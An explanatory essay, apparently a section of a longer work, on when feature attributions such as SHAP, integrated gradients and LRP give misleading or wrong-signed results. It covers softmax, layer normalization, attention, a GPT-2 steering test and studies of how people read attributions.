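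### "Bat" and "cave"

Suppose a classifier sorts short texts into animal, sport and other, and all three scores start at 0. The word "bat" adds 0.5 to the animal score and 3 to the sport score. The word "cave" subtracts 10 from the sport score.

| Words in the text | Animal score | Sport score | Other score | Probability of animal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.333 |
| "bat" | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.073 |
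| "cave" | 0 | −10 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Both | 0.5 | −7 | 0 | 0.622 |

In the full text, "bat" raises the probability of animal from 0.500 to 0.622, a removal effect of +0.12. On its own, it lowers the probability from 0.333 to 0.073, a first-entry effect of −0.26. The Shapley value is the average of the two, −0.07, so it has the wrong sign. "Cave" gets +0.36, and the two attributions add up to the total rise of 0.289, from 0.333 to 0.622.

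The slope of the softmax explains why the effect of "bat" reverses. If a word adds $w_k$ to the score of each class $k$, then introducing a little of it changes the probability of animal at the rate

$$p_{\text{animal}}\Bigl(w_{\text{animal}} - \sum_k p_k w_k\Bigr).$$

The sum is the average amount the word adds to a class's score, weighted by the current class probabilities. So a word raises a class's probability only if it adds more to that class's score than this average. For "bat", the average is 1.17 when neither word is present, well above the 0.5 that "bat" adds to the animal score. When "cave" is present and has ruled out sport, the average is only 0.25.

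Integrated gradients give "bat" the right sign here. If each word can be present in any amount from 0 to 1, the attribution of "bat" is +0.05. Both words increase together along the straight line, so the sport score falls from the start and the line never comes near a text with "bat" alone. But the sign depends on how much "cave" subtracts. If it subtracted 5 instead of 10, integrated gradients and Shapley values would both give "bat" about −0.08, while its removal effect would be +0.09.

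### Which output to explain

The attribution of "bat" also depends on which output the method explains:

| Output explained | Attribution of "bat" | Removal effect of "bat" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of animal | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Log odds of animal against the other two classes | −0.68 | +0.50 |
| Animal score | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Animal score minus other score | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Animal score minus sport score | −2.5 | −2.5 |

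The last three outputs are additive in the two words, so their attributions cannot be sign-inconsistent. But a single score is hard to interpret, because adding the same amount to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, a second network might have "bat" subtract 2.5 from animal, add nothing to sport and subtract 3 from other. It gives the same probabilities as the first for every text, but the attribution of "bat" for its animal score is −2.5.

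The difference between two scores avoids this ambiguity, because any amount added to both scores cancels. It equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so it shows how a word changed the probability of one class relative to the other. "Bat" favours animal over other and sport over animal, and both are true with or without "cave". *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of difference to explain a language model's choice between two forms of a verb.

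With two classes, the log odds are the difference between the two scores. With three or more, the log odds of one class against the rest involve the logarithm of a sum over the other classes, which reintroduces the interaction. Switching from probability to log odds therefore doesn't correct the sign for "bat".

The case for log odds is strongest when several pieces of evidence would each be enough on their own. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) studies models that return probabilities for a fixed list of options without generating any explanation. If a medical note contains two warning signs, deleting one might lower the log odds of an emergency from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so the deleted sign looks almost irrelevant on the probability scale.

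Delaunay tested both scales with planted rules, such as an instruction to treat a routine note as urgent if it contained either of two code words. SHAP ranked the code words at the top on both scales. The scales differed when Delaunay tried to recover the rule itself from pairwise interactions:

| Planted rule | Recovered on the probability scale | Recovered on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two words is enough | 82% | 100% |
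| Any of three words is enough | 57% | 89% |
| Two words are both needed | 100% | 92% |

Each row is based on fewer than 30 evaluations. The results support using log odds when the evidence is redundant, but probability worked at least as well when both words were necessary.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, recommend explaining whichever output people use. A bank that estimates its expected default rate should explain the probability, while a bank that accepts or rejects applicants should explain the decision. They simulated a million cases from a logistic regression with two independent features. With a moderate spread in the features and average log odds of 0, the log-odds attribution had the opposite sign from the probability attribution in 6.5% of cases and from the yes-or-no decision attribution in 21.6%.

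Such disagreements can occur with a single feature and no interaction. Suppose the background contains two people with log odds of 0 and 4, or probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98. A person with log odds of 1.8 is 0.2 below the average log odds, but their probability of 0.86 is 0.12 above the average probability. The attribution is −0.2 on one scale and +0.12 on the other, and each equals the removal effect on its own scale. The signs differ only because the baseline changes between scales, since the average probability is not the probability at the average log odds.

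Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) note in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that non-technical colleagues often find probabilities easier to understand. That is a good reason to use probabilities as the unit, but it doesn't make the −0.07 for "bat" easier to interpret.

### Layer normalization and the frozen scale

Networks also divide by a shared quantity internally. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each word or word fragment has a vector of activations, and the network's components add vectors to it. Layer normalization then subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A common variant skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The example below divides by the vector's length, which differs from the root mean square only by a constant factor.

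Suppose the vector is (1, 1). Its length is 1.41, so its first normalized entry is 0.71. A component then adds (1, 5), which makes the vector (2, 6) and its length 6.32. The first entry doubles, but its normalized value falls to 0.32. If a class score equals this normalized entry, the component has a removal effect of −0.39.

Researchers often measure such contributions with direct logit attribution. They run the network, record the divisor and treat it as a constant. In the example, the component and the original vector each get 1/6.32 = +0.16. These add up to the score of 0.32, but the component's attribution has the wrong sign. If the normalized value of the zero vector is taken to be 0, Shapley values give the component −0.10, which has the right sign, and the original vector +0.41.

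The sign is lost because freezing the divisor removes one of two terms. For a vector $x$ of length $\lVert x \rVert$, with normalized form $n = x / \lVert x \rVert$, adding a small amount of a component $o$ changes the first normalized entry at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\lVert x \rVert}\bigl(o_1 - n_1\,(n \cdot o)\bigr).$$

The first term is the component's own addition, and the second is the shrinkage it causes by making the vector longer. At (2, 6), the two terms together give −0.09, while the first alone gives +0.16. A component that adds (0, 5) to (1, 1) gets exactly 0 credit with a frozen divisor, even though it lowers the normalized entry from 0.71 to 0.16.

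*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) defends freezing the divisor by arguing that this makes the calculation linear without changing its result. This is true for the original input, but removing a component changes the vector and its divisor.

The error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares direct logit attribution with the exact change in the scores from subtracting a component's output just before the final normalization. In the original model, the attributions for attention heads (components that move information between words) were off by 49% of the true effect on average. In models without layer normalization, the two measures agreed exactly.

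One argument for freezing the divisor is that it isolates a component's direct contribution. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) points out that when researchers delete a component, normalization amplifies everything that remains, which can partly hide the loss. Ordinary slopes include this compensation, so they understate what the component contributed. In the example, +0.16 fairly describes what the component wrote into the first entry, but it is the wrong number for predicting what would happen without the component.

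The approximation remains common. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces computations in an image-generation model, freezes the normalization divisors. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) derives the slope of the final normalization but omits it from its score.

### Softmax inside attention

Transformers also use softmax in their attention layers. Each layer updates a word's vector with a weighted average of vectors computed from the words available to it. The softmax produces weights that add up to 1, so raising one word's weight lowers the total weight on the others.

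Suppose two words have values of 1 and 0.2 and equal weights, so their average is 0.6. If the weights are held constant, the second word gets a credit of ½ × 0.2 = +0.1. Without that word, the first would have all the weight and the average would be 1, so its removal effect is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. As with normalization, when the denominator is held constant, the credit includes what the word adds but leaves out how it dilutes the rest.

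*XAI for Transformers* (2022) proposes holding both the attention weights and the normalization divisor constant. This adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the output and passes credit back through the network one layer at a time. With constant weights, LRP can treat attention as a linear layer, so the credit still adds up, but none of it reaches the calculations that set the weights.

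Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send half of the credit for each product of weight and value to the weight. To pass this credit back through the softmax, they approximate the function by its slope at the actual input. If $r_i$ is the credit for weight $a_i$, the score $z_i$ behind that weight receives

$$z_i\Bigl(r_i - a_i \sum_j r_j\Bigr).$$

AttnLRP uses this rule for attention, but the class probabilities from the first example show what the approximation can lose. With both words present, the credit to pass back is the 0.622 probability of animal. The rule gives "bat" +0.117, close to its removal effect of +0.12. But it gives "cave" only +0.002, though removing "cave" would lower the probability by 0.55. Sport is already so unlikely that slightly weakening "cave" would barely change the probability of animal.

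The two words receive 0.119 in total, leaving 0.503 unattributed. Achtibat and colleagues treat such a remainder as a bias term. Arras and colleagues consider this justifiable because a softmax gives non-zero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. This explains 0.333 of the remainder, which is the probability animal would have with neither word. The other 0.170 is approximation error.

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared both approaches with removal effects, which they measured by masking one word or word fragment at a time. They used BERT, an older language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The table shows the average correlation with the removal effects on two datasets, SST and IMDB:

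| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Constant attention weights | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

Constant weights were clearly better on SST and about equal on IMDB. The correlations don't measure how many signs are wrong, but they are low enough that many could be. AttnLRP did slightly better on SST in a different test, which deletes words in order of their attributions and tracks the output. Achtibat and colleagues also found it more faithful than earlier methods on several larger models, so the ranking depends on the test and the model.

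You et al. found a second problem, which is that the credits from AttnLRP's rule for products depend on which numbers the network multiplies first. For 2 × 3 × 4 = 24, the rule gives credits of 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 and 3 first, and 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 and 4 first. In both networks, the removal effect of setting any one of the numbers to zero is 24.

### A steering test on GPT-2 Small

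*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether attributions predict what happens when researchers change a network's internal features. The experiments used GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, read the activations at layer 7 and rewrote each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 32,768.

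They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the features to predict whether a film review is positive. They then used SHAP to attribute the probe's log odds to the features, and averaged each feature's attributions over 2,000 sentences. Next, they steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature at a time at the last position in the sentence, and recorded the change in the model's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful".

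Across 116 features, these are the rank correlations between the attributions and the steering effects:

| Measure, from the linear probe | Size of the effect | Direction of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Probe weight | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP modestly predicted the size of the effects but did not predict their direction. SHAP results were similar for a probe with one hidden layer, at 0.279 for size and −0.157 for direction, though the direction figure was not statistically significant.

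The linear probe's log odds are additive, so interactions in the explained function cannot be the cause there. As with income in the first section, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times its distance from the background average. The background was 100 sentences from the same dataset, which Xie and Al-Moubayed had split at random. The average distance over the 2,000 sentences, including its sign, is therefore mostly due to chance. Steering always increased the feature, so the weight was the more relevant guide to direction, and it predicted direction fairly well.

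Attributions for individual sentences did somewhat better. Xie and Al-Moubayed set features to zero in 100 sentences and compared the effects with each sentence's own SHAP values. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation with direction was 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the other.

Several other things could weaken the results. SHAP explained the probe, while the steering test measured GPT-2, which may not use the features as the probe does. The "wonderful" minus "awful" measure moved in the expected direction only 77% of the time when Xie and Al-Moubayed deleted a word of known sentiment from a sentence. When they repeated the steering test with ten random draws of 20 features, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

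Interactions inside GPT-2 may still contribute, since the steered activations pass through further attention and normalization layers before the output. To separate that effect from the others, one would have to attribute GPT-2's own score difference to the features and compare each attribution, sentence by sentence, with the effect of removing that feature.

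## How people read a signed attribution, from a heart-disease model to user experiments

In the GPT-2 experiment, the researchers could check an attribution by changing a feature and running the model again. A doctor or a loan applicant usually has only the attribution's size and sign, and perhaps a chart, and has to guess what the model would do if a feature changed.

### Three readings of a heart-disease prediction

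Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's prediction of chronic heart disease. Their example uses models trained on a public dataset of heart patients. For one 43-year-old patient, the SHAP value for age is −0.22. Higher scores mean higher predicted risk, so this negative value counts towards "healthy".

The doctor then looks at a dependence plot, which has one dot per patient, with age on the horizontal axis and the SHAP value for age on the vertical axis. Most patients aged about 43 have values between −0.3 and −0.1. The value for a 53-year-old is about zero, and the dots rise with age. Günther and colleagues expect the doctor to draw three conclusions:

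- *Stability*: similar patients of a similar age have similar SHAP values for age.
- *Extrapolation*: this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53.
- *Monotonicity*: predicted risk rises with age.

All three can be wrong. Stability fails in a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained on the same data. Among one patient's 50 nearest neighbours, people of almost the same age have SHAP values for age with opposite signs. SHAP values add up to the difference between the output and its average, so they cannot all stay steady where the output jumps.

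The other two readings fail in a boosted-tree model. In a plot of one patient and 50 neighbours, the SHAP values for age rise with age. But when Günther and colleagues changed only this patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose.

The plot shows only one of the SHAP values that make up the prediction, and a change in age can alter the others. Günther and colleagues give the example of exercise-induced angina (chest pain). Among neighbours who have it, its SHAP value ranges from 0.3 to 0.5, so this value must depend on other features, possibly including age.

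A small invented model shows how this works. Suppose each year of age adds 0.02 to the score of a patient without angina but subtracts 0.01 from the score of a patient with it. In the background data, 20% of patients have angina, whatever their age. For a patient with angina, being ten years older has these effects:

| | Change over ten years |
|---|---|
| SHAP value for age | +0.02 |
| SHAP value for angina | −0.12 |
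| Score | −0.10 |

With two features, the slope of the SHAP value for age is the mean of this patient's own slope, −0.01 a year, and the background average slope, 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.2 × 0.01 = +0.014 a year. That mean is +0.002 a year, so the dots for patients with angina rise with age while their scores fall.

The attribution can also have the wrong sign. If the average age is 53, a 43-year-old with angina gets −0.02 for age, but the removal effect is +0.10, because this patient's score would be lower at 53. Günther and colleagues compare the slope of the plot with the slope of the prediction and do not report removal effects. So their counterexample shows that the plot can mislead readers about the direction of a change, but not that the patient's attribution has the wrong sign.

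### When the plot matches the model

The extrapolation and monotonicity readings are safe if the model is additive, because each SHAP value then depends only on its own feature. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with an additive model of the same data, where all the dots lie on one curve that matches how the prediction changes with age.

Few real models are additive, so they ask whether a model is nearly additive among similar patients. Their measure is how much a feature's SHAP value still varies among patients who share the same value of that feature. For feature $j$ in a region $U$ of similar patients, they require

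$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim U}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}(\phi_j(X) \mid X_j)\bigr] \le \varepsilon .$$

If this holds for all $d$ features, their theorem says that some additive model $g$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim U}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X))^2\bigr] \le d^2 \varepsilon .$$

Each term of $g$ is a feature's average SHAP value at a given value of that feature. The error $f - g$ is then the sum of $d$ residuals, each with a mean square of at most $\varepsilon$. The factor $d^2$ comes from the worst case, in which all the residuals rise and fall together.

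That makes the bound loose. With ten features and a leftover spread of 0.05 in each SHAP value, it allows a typical error of 0.5. If the leftovers were uncorrelated, the error would be about 0.16. Günther and colleagues suggest fitting $g$ and measuring its error directly, which avoids relying on the bound. Conversely, they prove that if a model is within $\varepsilon$ of an additive one everywhere, the leftover variance of each SHAP value is at most $4\varepsilon^2$. Widely scattered dots therefore prove that the model is not close to additive.

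The doctor's reading can be wrong even when the fit is perfect. The theorem covers the patients in the region, but changing one patient's age alone may create a patient unlike any of them. An example is the product $x_1 x_2$, with independent background features that both average 10 and a region around (30, 5) in which feature 2 is always $35 - x_1$. Each SHAP value there depends only on its own feature, so $\varepsilon$ is zero. Along the plot, the SHAP value for feature 1 falls by about 2.5 for each unit increase in feature 1, but raising feature 1 alone by one unit raises the product by 5.

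### The explanation card

Günther and colleagues propose an *explanation card* to warn readers about such cases. The card adds checks on the model and instructions for reading the explanation. In their example, the doctor's card first describes the region that the patient's 50 nearest neighbours span, which contains men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160.

For each feature, the card then shows the neighbours' SHAP values, a line fitted through them and two dotted lines that form an envelope. For age, the provider constructs the envelope as follows:

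1. Take each patient in the region and run the model at other ages within the region's range, with that patient's other features unchanged.
2. Shift the resulting curve up or down so that it passes through the patient's dot.
3. Draw the highest and lowest of these curves at every age.

In an additive model all the curves coincide, so the envelope shrinks to a single line. In the example card the envelope is narrow, and the doctor reads in the text that the plot roughly reflects how age affects the prediction. For the patient whose risk falls with age the envelope is wide, a sign that the doctor should not read a direction from the plot. The envelope would also reveal the problem with the product above, because it depends on the model's output when only one feature changes.

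A doctor cannot tell from a wide envelope which way this patient's risk would move. The provider must already have calculated the patient's own curve to draw the envelope, and that curve would show the direction. A region that runs from age 29 to 62 is also broad for a group of "similar patients".

Günther and colleagues accept that SHAP cards are technical and hope for simpler ones. They did not test the cards on users or check whether doctors draw the three conclusions, so both remain future work.

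They argue that cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to give the organisations that deploy them the information needed to interpret the output. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products.

### What documentation and published papers say about the sign

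Some documentation encourages the readings that a card would warn against. DataRobot's *SHAP reference*, a help page for a commercial machine-learning platform, says that SHAP values tell users about "the direction of the relationship (positive or negative)". This is wrong even for the linear credit score in the first section, where an income of 30 received an attribution of −40 although every extra thousand in income raises the score. The page also says, accurately, that SHAP values show how much each feature is responsible for a prediction's difference from the average. A user who reads only the first description will expect the sign to show what a higher income would do.

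Researchers make similar claims in print. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) reviews business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME, and finds that 75.4% interpreted attributions directionally. A typical claim is that a positive SHAP value means the variable has a "facilitative effect" on the outcome and a negative value a "suppressive" one. Such claims are about the world as well as the model, so they require the sign to match the model's behaviour and the model's behaviour to match reality.

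The review also recommends choosing features whose SHAP values are positive on average, because they supposedly have positive effects. But the sign of that average can depend on how the sample differs from the background data, as in the GPT-2 experiment.

### Experiments with people

Early user studies tested whether attributions seem natural or help people make decisions. In 2018, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* reported a survey of 34 people recruited online. Participants saw a small decision tree that predicted disease risk from fever and cough, then divided the credit for one person's risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which SHAP also gives. The survey supports the even split as a way to share credit, but participants did not have to predict how the risk would change without one of the symptoms.

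*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (2019) found no significant difference between people's accuracy before and after they saw SHAP values. Apart from the feature values, participants relied mainly on the model's confidence score. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reported a large experiment that included a placebo explanation. Attributions helped only marginally and in some cases led to worse decisions.

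A more recent study tested whether people understand what they see. Kaufman, Endres and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, recruited 818 people for a series of surveys, most of them with little or no experience of machine learning. Each person saw seven scenarios in which a model recommended whether to give someone a loan. They had to say whether the model would approve the loan, which feature had the most predictive power and which features pushed the model towards yes or no. In the first six surveys, 438 participants each saw one of six kinds of display:

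| Display | Comprehension | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 53.9 |

The first four displays explicitly show the size and direction of each feature's contribution. Anchors gives a rule under which the model's decision stays the same. Ceteris-paribus profiles plot how the output changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. This makes them the most direct answer to the doctor's question about age, but they came second to last on comprehension.

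This result depends heavily on the questions. To find which features push towards "yes", a participant with a SHAP plot only has to look at the colours, while a participant with profiles has to infer it from the curves. Kaufman and colleagues never asked participants what would happen if a feature changed. They also used the same contribution values across the displays wherever possible, so someone who repeated a sign-inconsistent attribution would presumably have scored a point.

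The correlation between how well people thought they understood the model and how well they did was only 0.33. People who understood more also trusted the model slightly less (a correlation of −0.28). That may have been sensible, because the model was biased in favour of men, and further analysis suggested that people trusted it less when they noticed the bias.

Professional users do not seem to make better decisions with attributions either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Participants judged whether each case was risky and saw the model's score, either without an explanation or with one of eight versions of Shapley values, shown as a bar chart with written reasons.

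None of the eight versions improved accuracy by a statistically significant amount over the score alone. The odds of a correct decision ranged from 0.76 to 1.19 times those without an explanation. Some versions clearly raised confidence, with the odds of reporting higher confidence 1.58 times as high for conditional SHAP and 1.49 times as high for a baseline of average values. For the version that matches interventional SHAP, the odds were 1.11 times as high, which is too close to 1 to show an effect. The paper's summary that explanations "consistently" raised confidence is therefore too strong.

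Different versions of Shapley values can give the same feature opposite signs, as earlier examples showed. Yet accuracy hardly depended on the version, perhaps because the signs rarely differed in these cases or because participants paid more attention to the score. The study did not ask participants what the signs meant, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The version that participants rated clearest takes each absent feature's stand-in value from a different background row. This removes the covariance from the formula for products, so it would also prevent the sign flips that correlated background data caused for products and ratios of positive inputs. The study gives no evidence that participants preferred it for that reason.

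Legal experts had more basic complaints. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed them explanations of a bank's automated credit decisions, including SHAP values and examples of similar applicants with a different outcome. Based on nine questionnaires and six interviews, the researchers concluded that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. The experts judged whether an explanation complied with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, largely by whether it would help people exercise their rights, such as contesting a decision. The group was too small to show how common these problems are.

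### Predicting the direction of a change

A more direct test would ask readers to predict the model's output. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two such tasks, citing Hase and Bansal (2020). In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In *counterfactual simulation*, they also see the original output and predict what happens when the input changes. Only counterfactual simulation tests whether someone can use an attribution's sign to predict which way the output will move.

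Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a test of the second kind, but their judges were two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, standing in for non-expert readers. The model under explanation forecast a household's weekly electricity use, mainly from its use in the previous seven weeks. For each of 60 weeks, Lukassen and colleagues changed the three features with the largest SHAP values. The judges then had to say whether the forecast would be higher, lower or within 5% of the original:

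| What the judges saw besides the input and the model's error statistics | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| SHAP values | 53% |
| SHAP values and a written explanation of them | 58% |

The difference between the two rows is not statistically significant. Both results beat the 33% expected from random guessing, but the forecast rose in 28 of the 60 weeks, so a judge who always answered "higher" would have scored 47%. The experiment had no condition without SHAP values, so we can't tell whether they helped. Because three features changed at once, we also can't trace a wrong answer to one misleading sign.

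In a separate test, the judges estimated the size of each forecast's error. A written explanation for the wrong week raised their confidence about as much as one for the right week, and neither made their estimates more accurate. The results resemble those of the human studies, but Lukassen and colleagues stress that they still need to be checked with people.

None of these studies isolates wrong signs caused by interaction. An experiment could do so with the product and the additive model from the section on products. The two models have the same two outputs and the same attributions, but they respond in opposite directions when feature 1 is reset. Participants who saw only the outputs and attributions would on average predict the direction correctly half the time. The experiment would measure what they assume, how confident they are, and whether a warning like the one on an explanation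 card changes their answers.

### When people act on an explanation

A misread sign does the most damage when someone spends money or effort because of it. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) study this in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* using mathematics and simulated customers, with no human participants.

One of their examples is the model $g(x) = x_1 - x_2^2$, where a lower score is better, and a customer at (16, 4). The Shapley value of feature 2 depends on the background data:

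| Background values of feature 2 | Average of $x_2^2$ | Shapley value | Slope at $x_2 = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 2 to 5 | 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 | −8 |
| Uniform from 2 to 8 | 28 | 28 − 16 = +12 | −8 |

The customer should raise feature 2 in both cases. But someone who sees +12 may conclude that feature 2 is increasing the score and cut the feature from 4 to 3, which raises the score from 0 to 7. This model is additive, so neither attribution is sign-inconsistent. As with income in the linear credit score, the sign only reflects the comparison with the background.

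Vo and colleagues then ask when an explanation can be safe to act on. Suppose the explanation leads a customer at $x_0$ to believe that the model is $f$ when it is really $g$. The customer picks the change that seems best after subtracting its cost. If this never leaves the customer worse off, whatever the costs, then

$$f(x_0) - f(x) \le g(x_0) - g(x) \quad \text{for every } x \text{ with } g(x) < g(x_0).$$

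The explanation must not overstate the benefit of any change that really helps. If it did, the change could cost more than its real benefit but less than the overstated one, and the customer would pay more than the change was worth.

This can happen even when the direction is right. Vo and colleagues take a risk score of $x^2$ and a customer at 5, and give the customer the tangent line at that point. The line predicts that moving from 5 to 2 will lower the score by 30, but the score falls by only 21. If the move costs 27, the customer expects to gain 3 but loses 6.

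Applying the condition to SHAP values requires an assumption about the reader, because SHAP values do not come with a function $f$. Suppose readers expect that resetting a feature to its reference value will remove its attribution from the output. Then the attribution to balance in the loan section violates the condition, because readers would expect utilization to drop three times as much as it does.

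By the same reasoning, an explanation must not imply that a change will help when it won't, although this is not part of the condition as stated. A sign-inconsistent attribution, such as the one for equity at the loss-making firm, breaks this rule.

Vo and colleagues also tested explanations on 100 simulated customers, each described by a single feature. LIME left 95% of them worse off, and a quadratic approximation of the model left 49% worse off. They did not test SHAP, because it gives no clear guidance on how to act and customers' responses would be hard to model. Because there was only one feature, interactions between features cannot explain these results.

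Their alternative is to recommend an action and state the score it would produce. The customer compares the benefit with the cost, then takes the action or changes nothing. No simulated customer ended up worse off, even when the recommendations were random, because the simulation assumes that customers know the exact benefit and never try anything else. Like the responsiveness scores in the loan section, a recommended action describes the effect of a change, so the reader doesn't have to infer it from a share of the output.

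Vo and colleagues also prove that recommended actions can produce any set of harmless responses that other explanations can. But a lender or insurer can choose suitable recommendations only if customers with the same recorded features respond in the same way to the same explanation. To meet this condition, it may first have to ask customers about their preferences.

Real applicants also need time to act, and their circumstances may change in the meantime. Günther and colleagues address this with a second explanation card, for a refused loan applicant with no savings. It recommends saving 100 Deutschmarks (the currency in the dataset) or more. It also says that the advice holds only if the applicant does not open a checking account, and that a change in job or number of dependants could alter the decision.

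## What the cases share and what general results prove

The table below compares one attribution from each case with the feature's removal effect and local slope. Ratios get two rows because they can go wrong in two ways. The F1 row uses integrated gradients and the others use Shapley values. The heart-disease row comes from the small invented model in the previous section.

| Output explained | Reference | Attribution | Removal effect | Local slope | Cause of the trouble |
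|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1) | (0, −2) | Feature 1: −0.5 | +1 | +1 | Effect reverses |
| Return on equity, −10/100 | A firm with 30/50 | Equity: −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.001 per unit | Effect reverses |
| Debt-to-income ratio, 15/10 | Two people, with 20/1 and 2/100 | Debt: −1.02 | +0.4 | +0.1 per thousand | Averaging over background data |
| F1 score, precision 0.3 and recall 0.9 | Both zero | Recall: +0.11, down from +0.15 at recall 0.3 | +0.45 | +0.125 | The line from baseline to input moves |
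| Utilization, $9,000/$10,000 | $1,500/$2,000 | Balance: +225 points | +75 points | +0.01 points per dollar | Impossible hybrid record |
| Probability of animal | Neither word | "Bat": −0.07 | +0.12 | +0.12 | Effect reverses |
| Heart-disease score at 43, with angina | Average age 53, 20% with angina | Age: −0.02 | +0.10 | −0.01 per year | Effect reverses |

Five rows are sign-inconsistent in the strict sense: the product, return on equity, debt, "bat" and age. In four of them, the feature raises the output in some circumstances and lowers it in others, but more debt raises the ratio at every income.

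The attributions for recall and balance have the right sign, but the one for recall misleads someone who compares two explanations, and the one for balance misleads someone who takes its size as the effect of paying off the debt. Changing the output scale can also mislead. In the section on class probabilities, one person got −0.2 in log odds and +0.12 in probability, and both signs were correct.

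Whether an attribution should have the same sign as the slope depends on whether the feature is above or below its reference. The patient's age is below the reference, so a correct attribution would have the opposite sign to the slope. The −0.02 has the same sign, so it is wrong. In the first section, the −40 for income correctly had the opposite sign to its slope.

All five wrong signs depend on outputs far from the case being explained, such as the product at (1, −2) or the probability for a text containing only "bat". A general theorem starts from the same observation.

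### Guessing the slope from an attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, treat the reading of an attribution as a test. A user wants to know whether the output rises or falls when one feature increases slightly. The user sees the attributions $\phi$ but not the model, and answers "rises" with probability $h(\phi)$. The function $h$ can be any rule at all. Two numbers describe how well the rule does in the worst case:

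$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \text{ rising}} h(\phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \text{ falling}} \bigl[1 - h(\phi(f))\bigr].$$

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. A coin toss scores ½ and ½, and always answering "rises" scores 1 and 0. The theorem is that if the attribution method is complete and linear, no rule's two scores can add up to more than 1. A method is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sums of its attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

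The theorem assumes that some of the reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour near the input does not determine its behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this second condition.

Two models with a single feature are enough to show why the theorem holds. Let $A(x) = x$ and $B(x) = \min(2x,\ 6 - x)$, with an input of 3 and a baseline of 0:

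| | Output at 0 | Output at 3 | Attribution | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 3 | +3 | +1 |
| Model B | 0 | 3 | +3 | −1 |

A user who sees an attribution of +3 will answer "rises" with some probability $q$. That answer is right for A and wrong for B, so sensitivity is at most $q$ and specificity is at most $1 - q$.

We can also give Model B any attribution without changing its behaviour near 3. We keep the model unchanged from 2 upwards, where it falls from 4, and replace the part below 2 with a straight line from $c$ at 0 to 4 at 2. The attribution becomes $3 - c$, which can be any number, while the output at 3 stays 3 and the slope there stays −1. The general proof also uses additive models, which let us adjust each feature's term separately.

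Bilodeau and colleagues extend the result to other uses of attributions, including recourse and finding spurious features, which a model relies on but shouldn't.

### From the worst case to ordinary models

An attribution's sign can be a poor guide to the slope even in very simple models, not only in the kind a worst-case theorem could rest on, which may never arise in practice.

For the quadratic $f(x) = a + bx + cx^2$, an input of 1 and a baseline of −1 give an attribution of $2b$, while the slope at the input is $b + 2c$. If $b$ and $c$ are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the signs differ in about 35% of draws. With a baseline of 0, the attribution is $b + c$, which is much more strongly correlated with the slope, and the signs differ in only about 10% of draws.

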